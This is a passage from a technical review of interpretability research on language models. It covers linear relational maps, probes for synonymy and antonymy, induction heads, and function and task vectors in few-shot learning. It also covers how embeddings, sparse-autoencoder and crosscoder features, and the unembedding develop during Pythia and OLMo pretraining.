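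In the simplest case, the two models have vectors of the same length, and their hidden states and the differences between their unembedding rows span the whole space. Earlier work had shown that the final hidden states f and f̃ of two such models differ only by an invertible matrix M, so f = Mf̃. Now suppose that adding the words of a relation, q, after any subject text, s, has a linear effect in the first model:

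f(s, q) = A·f(s) + a

Replacing f with Mf̃ on both sides and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

f̃(s, q) = (M⁻¹AM)·f̃(s) + M⁻¹a

which is a linear map in the second model.

The general theorem also covers models whose vectors have different lengths or don't span the whole space. Some directions in the hidden state may then have no effect on any probability. A model could distort the hidden state along these directions in any way without changing its predictions, so linearity carries over only if it lies in the parts of the vectors that affect the scores.

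The theorem implies that linearity depends partly on the probabilities a model learns, but it doesn't explain why those probabilities make some relations linear and others not. Marconato and colleagues point out that the definitions would apply equally well to random strings of characters, and that the relations found in practice probably reflect regularities in human text. The theorem also requires models to make identical predictions for every text, which separately trained models never do. It concerns final hidden states, whereas the maps of Hernandez and colleagues start from an earlier layer. According to Rohweder and colleagues, a 2026 study by Valer and colleagues found that linearity varies between models, layers and wordings of the same relation.

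### Synonyms, opposites and categories

If a relation is linear as Marconato and colleagues define it, a linear probe on the subject's hidden state alone can reproduce the model's probabilities for a chosen set of answers. Probes can also test whether a model's hidden states encode how two given words are related.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonymy, antonymy (opposites), hypernymy (a more general term, such as "animal" for "dog") and hyponymy (a more specific one, such as "beagle" for "dog"). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and placed each pair in neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They trained a probe to identify the relation from the sentence's average hidden state. No word appeared in both the training and the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by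 memorizing words.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponymy | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernymy | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonymy | 49% | 54% | 74% |

The table shows the accuracy in the best layer, and guessing among the five classes would give 20%. Antonymy was easiest in all three models, although opposites such as "happy" and "sad" occur in similar contexts. The cosine similarity of two words' hidden states hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms, but the probe could use specific directions that an overall similarity measure misses.

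The probe learned the direction of category relations unevenly. Swapping the two words in a pair should turn hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. In Llama, the swap lowered accuracy from 88% to 81% for pairs that started as hypernyms, but from 89% to 65% for pairs that started as hyponyms. Accuracy on unrelated pairs stayed at 91%, so the change in word order alone doesn't explain the drop. The probe may have relied partly on which kinds of words usually came first in its training pairs.

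To test the signals causally, Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder on Llama's hidden states and selected the 256 dictionary vectors, or features, that mattered most to the probe for each relation. Adding these features to unrelated pairs increased the share of those pairs that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from pairs that had the relation changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 24% to 62% of cases. Changing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. The interventions had weak or unstable effects in the two smaller models.

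These interventions changed the probe's answers, but the researchers did not measure whether they also changed Llama's next-token predictions. Experiments on GPT-J give stronger causal evidence for antonymy, because edits based on the relation's linear map changed the model's predicted opposite of an adjective 86% of the time.

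## Relations inferred from examples in the prompt, from 2023

A language model can continue the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" with "dry", even though the prompt does not name the relation. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and a prompt with a few worked examples a few-shot prompt. The weights stay fixed while the model reads, so the hidden states must carry information about the relation from the examples to the position where the model predicts the answer.

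### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a simple mechanism of this kind, which copies from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. This takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next position. The hidden state at "Dursley" then records that "Mrs" came before it.
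2. At the second "Mrs", the query of the later head, the induction head, matches keys that record "Mrs" as the previous token. The head therefore attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to and raises that token's score.

The weights here encode a procedure rather than particular word pairs. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs do not help.

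They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A drop of 0.4 means that the probability a model assigns to the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with only one layer developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

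The change was visible in a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the change, the model was better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether the heads cause the improvement or only appear at the same time, the researchers changed the architecture. They mixed each position's key with the key from the previous position, which lets a single layer do the work of both heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational, so some other change at the same point in training, such as a general ability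 to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

Literal copying can't complete "wet:" because neither "wet" nor "dry" appears earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that heads of this kind in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical. "Wet" might then match "hot", but copying the next word would give "cold". To answer "dry", the model has to represent the relation between "hot" and "cold" separately from the words themselves.

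### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a vector that represents the relation itself. They first averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token of many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 to prompts that contained a word but no examples, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

Such an average contains everything the prompts have in common, so the researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the relation:

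1. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts that illustrate the same relation.
2. They shuffled the answers in new prompts, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, wet:", so that the examples no longer showed a consistent relation.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. If "dry" went from 5% to 12%, for instance, the head's effect was 7 percentage points.
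4. They repeated this for every head, averaged the effects over many relations and kept the heads with the largest effects.
5. They added up the selected heads' average outputs for one relation. The sum is that relation's function vector.

The same 10 selected attention heads, out of GPT-J's 448, supply the function vector for every relation, and only their outputs differ between relations. Most of the ten are in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

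The main test covered antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. The researchers added each function vector to the hidden state of the last token, at a layer about a third of the way through the network.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
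| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These scores include only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Averaging the whole hidden state restored much less, 9.5% in GPT-J when the prompt had no examples. On 34 further tasks, also without examples, function vectors scored 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

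The vectors also work in ordinary sentences, sometimes even when the wording calls for a different relation. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym of x 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without it.

### How one vector can reverse every word

A function vector can change "hot" to "cold" and also "cold" to "hot" if a nonlinear layer comes after it, whereas no single offset between word vectors can do both.

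Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state, t, is 1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold". Another coordinate, r, is normally 0, and the function vector adds 1 to it. The next MLP layer has two neurons, with activations a = max(0, t + r − 1) and b = max(0, −t + r − 1), and adds −2a + 2b to t.

| Word | Function vector | t before | a | b | t after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hot | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
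| cold | no | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| cold | yes | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The vector is the same for both words, but the layer lowers t for "hot" and raises it for "cold". Adding the vector after this layer would not change t. Todd and colleagues found a similar limit in real models, where function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers. They concluded that the vector triggers a computation that later layers carry out. A linear relational embedding, by contrast, contains the whole map from subject to object.

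Function vectors might work simply by making the right kind of answer more likely, such as any capital city. This could explain much of the result for capitals, but little of the one for antonyms. When the researchers applied the unembedding to the vector for capitals, the top tokens included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built new vectors that gave the same top 100 tokens as the originals. Without examples, the new vector for capitals scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The new vector for antonyms scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2%.

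Some function vectors can also be combined by addition. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. The resulting vector should produce the capital of the last country. In GPT-J it did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples of the combined task. The same method scored 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translations. In some cases, choosing a word from a list and transforming it may be separate operations, but the model doesn't always combine them by addition.

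### From several examples to one vector

In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson reported a similar finding, which they called task vectors. Their method takes the whole hidden state at the separator after the last query, such as the arrow in "fast →", without selecting any heads. It then uses this state to replace the one at the same position in a prompt without examples. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, compared the two methods and found that task vectors tended to work better in later layers. They suggest that replacing the hidden state, unlike adding a vector to it, can overwrite what earlier layers have computed.

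Each example seems to contribute its own part of the function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They blocked the last token's attention to all but one example and recorded the function vector that example produced. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The weights depended only on each example's position, so they were the same for every prompt. The sum also reproduced most of the full vector's effect on prompts without examples.

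This account is incomplete when some examples are ambiguous. If the task is to capitalise words, "Paris: Paris" also fits a rule of copying them unchanged. In prompts that mixed ambiguous and clear examples, the selected heads attended more to the clear ones. This preference disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones. The preference was stronger when the examples could attend to one another, so the model also uses earlier examples to determine which later ones are informative.

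Task vectors can also form in transformers that haven't been trained on language. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers to infer linear functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. A vector taken from the examples reduced the error on a new input to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The error was lower still with the examples themselves. No such vector formed when a separator token stood between each input and its output, although Hendel's method relies on a separator in language models. The researchers suggest that language models use the separator's meaning to gather information about the task, while nothing in training from scratch leads a network to do so.

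### Heads that help and heads that hinder

In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads across twelve models. Wang (2026) reports in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that they found function-vector heads contribute more to few-shot performance, especially in larger models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier work on induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss over ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur. Yin and Steinhardt also found evidence that some function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, so copying may be an early stage in learning to use examples more abstractly.

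Some attention heads that respond to the task oppose the right answer. Wang gave three small Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule (such as A if the sum is above 7), and asked them to label a fifth pair. For each combination of model and rule family, 8 to 11 heads supported the correct label and 3 to 6 opposed it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

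The effects of supporting and opposing heads can also cancel out. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct label against the wrong one by 0.25, while removing the opposing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups at once had almost no effect, which could lead a researcher to conclude that these heads do nothing.

The models answered only 55–61% of these two-choice questions correctly to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about heads in a model that does the task well. Wang also used a different method from Todd and colleagues to select the heads, and some of them may not qualify as function-vector heads under the original definition. The heads' roles also varied by task, with one group working against the correct label on the number task but supporting correct answers on antonyms.

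### Patterns over arbitrary tokens

For antonyms, the model can draw on what it learned about words in training. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed this help by using random tokens in one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. After "lamp tree lamp" and "fork cloud fork", for instance, the model should complete "moon chair" with "moon". Llama 3 70B did this correctly 95% of the time after two examples. The researchers propose that it works in three stages:

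1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" replace tokens with variables. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the first and copies information about its position, which marks the token as a repeat of item A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the pattern of variables. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last item of each example and predict that A comes next.
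3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that A stands for in the current line, "moon", and raise its score.

To test the first two stages, the researchers built pairs of prompts with the same answer but different patterns. Here is a shortened version with one example per prompt:

| | Example | Line to complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt (ABA) | lamp tree lamp | moon chair | moon |
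| Second prompt (ABB) | tree lamp lamp | chair moon | moon |

The researchers copied the output of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head carries the token "moon", the answer should stay the same. If it carries the variable B, the model should answer "chair", the second item in the first prompt's unfinished line, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Some early heads at the end of each example, and some middle heads at the end of the prompt, shifted the scores towards "chair". For the third stage, the researchers kept the pattern and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished line. Copying the output of certain later heads then changed the answer to the other token.

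They also removed the heads with the strongest effects, one type at a time, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers had a comparable result only after nearly all heads were gone.

The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, and the correlation between a head's scores for the two roles was only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function-vector scores measured on the same ABA and ABB prompts. A function vector may therefore be the output of heads that continue a pattern over abstract variables, at least in tasks like this one.

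These mechanisms are only approximately symbolic, because the outputs of the first two types of head still contained some information about the particular tokens, which a pure variable would not. The experiment shows how a model can apply a pattern to unfamiliar material. But the task requires only one relation, whether two tokens are the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the model finds opposites or capitals in the same way.

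### Mappings that one vector fails to carry

Models can learn some tasks from examples but fail at them when the examples are compressed into one vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined tasks with their reverse. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the model has to switch each letter to the opposite case. They tested Llama-7B with ten examples and with a task vector taken from such prompts.

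| Two-way task | With ten examples | With a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Present and past tense | 52% | 33% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |

The task vector's clearest failure is on upper and lower case, because the model makes no mistakes there when given the examples. The task vector scored 91% for upper case and 99% for lower case when each was tested separately, but in the combined task it often produced the right letter in the wrong case. The low scores for French and past tenses are harder to interpret, because the model was right only about half the time even with the examples.

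Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example, made from a weighted sum of the real ones. In a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention, one example with input p and output q gives the matrix W = qpᵀ, which maps every input to a multiple of q. If W takes x to y and y back to x, both must be multiples of q, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to y then gives c²x, so c must be 1, which copies x, or −1, which reverses its sign.

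Performance held up best on copying and antonyms, as the argument predicts. The antonym result fits the argument only if opposites have roughly opposite vectors in the relevant part of the hidden state, like "hot" and "cold" in the two-neuron example. The proof doesn't cover the nonlinear layers of a real language model, so the experimental evidence that a limit exists is stronger than the theoretical evidence for its cause.

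Yanaka and Yamamoto found another weakness when they tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on negation. One task was to find the negating word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", and another was to find the words it applies to. Vectors for the first task restored about 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen's. Vectors for the second restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the method and the form of the answer. The vector may fail to represent which words a negation covers, or it may be poor at producing answers of several words.

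### The same relation in another format

A function vector that represented only the relation would be similar however the examples presented it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation in open-ended English examples, open-ended French or Spanish examples, and English multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended prompts were almost at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

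The researchers then used a different method to select heads, choosing those whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, whatever the format. They called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In every model, the top 20 heads for each kind of vector had at most four in common.

To compare the effects, they used prompts that began with antonyms and then switched to French translations. When the last word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and only 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector changed this as follows:

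| Source of the antonym vector | Main effect of the function vector | Effect of the concept vector on "sweet" |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" rises by 56 points | +49 points |
| French examples | Beginnings of French words rise, the top two by 31 and 27 points | +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket rises by 53 points | +35 points |

The concept vector favoured the English antonym in all three cases, while the function vector also carried over the language or layout of its source. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the format stayed the same, and they had very little effect in prompts without examples. These models contain a more abstract representation of the relation, but it isn't the main driver of their few-shot answers.

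This seems to conflict with Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors work in many contexts. However, Todd and colleagues took their vectors from open-ended examples and mainly varied the prompts they inserted them into, whereas Opiełka and colleagues varied the prompts they took the vectors from. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model has to predict a bracket before the answer, so attention heads at the last position may carry information about the layout.

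Anthropic found clearer signs of a shared operation in 2025, when it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers tracked how the model's features influence one another, where features are dictionary vectors much like those of a sparse autoencoder. In all three languages, the model used the same features for "small" and for the idea of an opposite, and these activated features for "large". Other features determined the language of the answer.

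The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the word for "cold" in that language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The operation, the word it applies to and the output language are therefore at least partly separable inside this model.

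These prompts name the relation, so the experiment doesn't show how a model infers "opposite" from examples. But it suggests how the results on format could be consistent with each other. Adding a function vector from French examples may activate both a shared operation for opposites and the features for French. The operation would then be reusable, but the signal that activates it would depend on the form of the few-shot examples.

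## When embeddings and relations form during pretraining, from 2023

To find out when and in what order embeddings and relations form, researchers need checkpoints saved during training, because a finished model shows only the result. For a long time, few developers of large models published them. In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. The checkpoints run from step 0, when the weights are random, to step 143,000, and are closest together at the start. Each step processes about two million tokens, so a full run covers about 286 billion. The Allen Institute for AI followed with OLMo, a series of models trained on trillions of tokens, some with hundreds of checkpoints.

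The developers also published the training text in the order the models were trained on it, so researchers can count how often a word or a fact had appeared by a given checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints shows only correlations, because two things that change together may have a common cause. To show that one causes the other, researchers have to change the training and rerun it, which few studies have done.

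### The embedding matrix

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between vectors instead of the vectors themselves. For meaning, they checked whether word pairs that people had rated as more similar had closer embeddings. For grammar, they set the distance between two words to 0 if the words shared a part of speech or a verb class and to 1 otherwise, then correlated these distances with those between the embeddings.

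In Pythia, the correlation with human similarity ratings nearly reached its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. The correlations with parts of speech and verb classes peaked at around 15% of training and then settled slightly lower. The results for OLMo were similar, except that the correlation with parts of speech kept rising after the same early jump.

Pythia's final embeddings captured similarity between words much better than relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but refer to very different things. The embeddings had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings of similarity and only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe vectors. The training task probably explains the difference, because "car" and "truck" can come before many of the same words, while "car" and "road" mainly share a topic.

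Word frequency affected how soon embeddings settled. Papadimitriou and Prince split the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 and measured how soon the distances within each group resembled those in the finished model. The top 100 words settled clearly faster than even the next 100. They were also the only group whose final arrangement had no correlation with the random starting vectors. The other 900 words, though also common, kept a trace of their starting positions.

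The pattern reverses when measured per exposure, because a less common word moves further each time it appears. This may be partly because Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens. The study can't separate frequency from grammatical role, since the most common words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of".

The embeddings kept changing long after these correlations levelled off. Between step 20,000 and the end, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Words of similar frequency also drew steadily closer throughout training. Broad distinctions thus formed before the details of rare words. This is the order expected from mode-by-mode theory, although the study did not measure modes.

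### How sparse autoencoders and crosscoders work

Distances between embeddings say nothing about the hidden states in later layers. These are harder to follow because a hidden state seems to carry many more properties than it has coordinates, so a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned vectors, try to separate the properties. For a hidden state x, such a network computes

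f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f is a list of activations, usually much longer than x, and each column of D is the vector for one feature. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while penalising active features, so only a few are active at once. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

A separate autoencoder for every checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries, and feature 500 in one would have no connection with feature 500 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together:

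f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂_t = D_t f + c_t

The text at a given position produces one hidden state x_t at each checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines these into a single list of activations, then rebuilds each hidden state using feature vectors specific to that checkpoint. The penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the length of its vector at each checkpoint, so the crosscoder shortens the vector wherever the feature isn't needed.

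Suppose a model at first only registers that a word ends in "s", and later also registers whether it is plural:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for "dogs" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Hidden state for "bus" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector for the feature "ends in s" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector for the feature "plural noun" | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both features are active for "dogs", but only the first is active for "bus". With these vectors, the crosscoder rebuilds all four hidden states exactly. The plural feature has length 0 at the first checkpoint and length 1 at the second, so it must have formed between them.

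### Features of the hidden states

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, and most of them lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. A typical feature's vector before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to its vector afterwards, and after that step it changed direction gradually.

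In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for induction mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction depends on information about previous tokens. But the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' study formed at the equivalent of steps 1,250 to 2,500 in Pythia. Induction heads may therefore exist well before the middle layer has strong features for the patterns they detect, although the two studies used different models and measures.

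More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features and found a correlation of 0.31 between complexity and peak time. Some features formed abruptly and others slowly, so the smooth growth of number features is not unusual. Using sparse autoencoders, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also report in *The Birth of Knowledge* that features for particular subjects appear at certain points in training and at certain model sizes.

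The length of a feature's vector shows that a feature is present, but not that the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much each feature helps a model choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". They used gradients to estimate how setting the feature to zero would change the log-odds between the two forms. They then expressed the size of this effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total over three checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, some of the features were:

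| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model seems to start with detectors for particular tokens and gradually shift towards detectors for grammatical classes. This shift continued after its accuracy on these questions had levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, so a model's method can change while its accuracy stays flat. The shares compare each feature only with itself, so a feature with a share of 0.99 at one checkpoint may still have a small effect there.

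Early in the training of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, many features responded to only one language. Later features more often responded to several. For example, one feature for "boss" responded to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". Between 55 and 341 billion training tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to share more of their most important agreement features, although accuracy hardly changed. Many of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation.

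Bayazit and colleagues point out that gradient estimates do not guarantee a causal effect and that labelling features is partly subjective. Even an exact measurement of this kind would describe a fixed checkpoint without explaining why training produced a feature at that point.

### The unembedding develops at its own pace

The estimated effect of a feature on the verb also depends on the unembedding, which is itself still changing. He et al. tracked these changes with a crosscoder, giving it each token's row of the unembedding at 32 checkpoints instead of hidden states. A feature is then a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, so a hidden state that points in this direction changes the scores of the whole group together. The method covers the entire vocabulary without running any text through the model.

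To find when the matrix changes most, the researchers combined six measures, such as how far features rotate and how much they grow between neighbouring checkpoints. The combined score is high only when several kinds of change coincide. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, it peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. The peak stood out from versions of the data in which the researchers shifted the six measures in time. It fell in the same window for 20 of 21 dictionaries. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked 1–3% of the way through the main training phase, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

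The rows also began to encode categories of meaning around this time. He and colleagues trained probes on the rows of Pythia-160M to recognise 35 broad categories from WordNet, such as animals. Median probe accuracy rose from 50%, or chance, before pretraining to 87% at the end. The probes could detect every category by step 1,000, and 33 of the 35 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Word frequency, word length and similar properties could not explain the result.

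### Information the model can't yet express

A change in the score of token v between two checkpoints has three parts:

Δ(h·w_v) = Δh·w_v + h·Δw_v + Δh·Δw_v

The first comes from the change in the hidden state h, the second from the change in the token's unembedding row w_v, and the third from both changing together. A later checkpoint could therefore give a better answer because of a better hidden state, a better unembedding, or both.

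The choice between "is" and "are" illustrates this. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates. The first is always 1, and the second is −1 after a singular subject and 1 after a plural one. Early in training, the word "is" has the row (1, 0) and "are" has the row (0.5, 0.3). Later, "is" has the row (1, −0.5) and "are" has the row (0.5, 0.8).

| Subject | Hidden state | Early scores for "is" and "are" | Later scores for "is" and "are" |
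|---|---|---|---|
| The key | (1, −1) | 1 and 0.2 | 1.5 and −0.3 |
| The keys | (1, 1) | 1 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 1.3 |

With the early rows, the model always gives "is" the higher probability, so it gets half of a balanced test right, no better than guessing. A probe that reads the second coordinate gets everything right. With the later rows, the model gives the correct verb both times, although the hidden states have not changed.

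He and colleagues found such a gap in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe on the final hidden state could identify the number of the subject almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Control probes stayed near chance. Applying the unembeddings of other intermediate checkpoints to the same hidden states did no better than chance, so this case is less simple than the example. The hidden states may also have to change before any of these unembeddings can use the information about number.

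A later unembedding did help predict ordinary text. Applying the unembedding from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages by 1.50, which makes the correct token typically about 4.5 times as probable. The reduction was only 0.15 for hidden states from step 512.

Swapping matrices between checkpoints can also mislead. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for 80% of prompts, and swapping in the final unembedding matrix raised this to 92.5%. But when the researchers first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depended on the whole matrix's orientation, not just the relative arrangement of its rows.

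The choice of verb depended on only a few directions. When the researchers rebuilt the final unembedding from its features and applied it to hidden states from step 1,000, it chose the correct verb 90% of the time. Removing eight features lowered accuracy to 49%, while keeping only those eight gave 94%. This causal intervention changed the finished matrix rather than the training process.

### Changing the learning rate of one matrix

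He and colleagues also intervened in training. They trained four small models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order and from the same starting weights. Three differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, or four times the normal rate. The fourth had the normal rate but a shorter warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises from near zero.

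| Learning rate of the unembedding | Step at which the median feature peaks | Outputs catch up with the probe by |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 128 | step 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | step 1,024 |
| Four times | 32 | step 1,024 |

This probe predicted how common the next token would be, rather than whether a subject was singular or plural. The early gap between the probe and the model's outputs was largest with the slow unembedding and smallest with the fast one. After 270 million tokens, the loss was 1.20 lower with the fast unembedding than with the normal one. By the end of the runs, all losses were within 0.06 of one another.

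Since only one setting differed, these runs show that how fast the unembedding trains can affect when a model's outputs reflect what its hidden states contain. The shorter warm-up made no visible difference, but it only about doubles the early learning rate. A fourfold change had moved the peak by one checkpoint, so the effect of a twofold change could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment is also small, with one run per setting, and the unembedding makes up 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

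The results are a reason to be cautious about any date based on a model's outputs. If a model first answers correctly at step 1,000, its hidden states may have contained the answer earlier. The same applies to dates based on the loss, the probability of a token, or estimates of how much a feature contributes to an answer. The first checkpoint in Bayazit and colleagues' table, at 1 billion tokens, is about step 512, just as the unembedding begins to reorganise. A feature for plural nouns could exist at that checkpoint and still have little effect on the verb. Dates based on probes, distances between embeddings or the lengths of feature vectors do not have this problem. But a probe can find information long before the model uses it, so researchers need both kinds of measurement to date an ability.

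### A timetable for Pythia

All Pythia models train for the same number of steps, so results from different model sizes can be combined into one timetable. The timetable is only approximate, because the studies used different checkpoints and the models may not develop at the same speed.

| What changes | Model | Measure | Steps | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model goes from guessing the verb form to over 90% correct | 1B | Outputs | 64–2,000 | 0.04–1.4% |
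| Unembedding rows separate word categories | 160M | Probe on the rows | Mostly 128–1,000 | 0.1–0.7% |
| Hidden states encode the subject's number | 6.9B | Probe | By 512 | 0.4% |
| The unembedding reorganises | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | Crosscoder on the rows | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% |
| Most lasting features begin to form | 160M, 6.9B | Crosscoder on hidden states | About 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Embeddings reflect human similarity ratings | 12B | Distances | By 10,000 | 7% |
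| Embeddings reflect word classes most closely | 12B | Distances | About 20,000 | 15% |
| Induction features appear | 6.9B | Crosscoder on hidden states | Mostly 10,000–100,000 | 7–70% |

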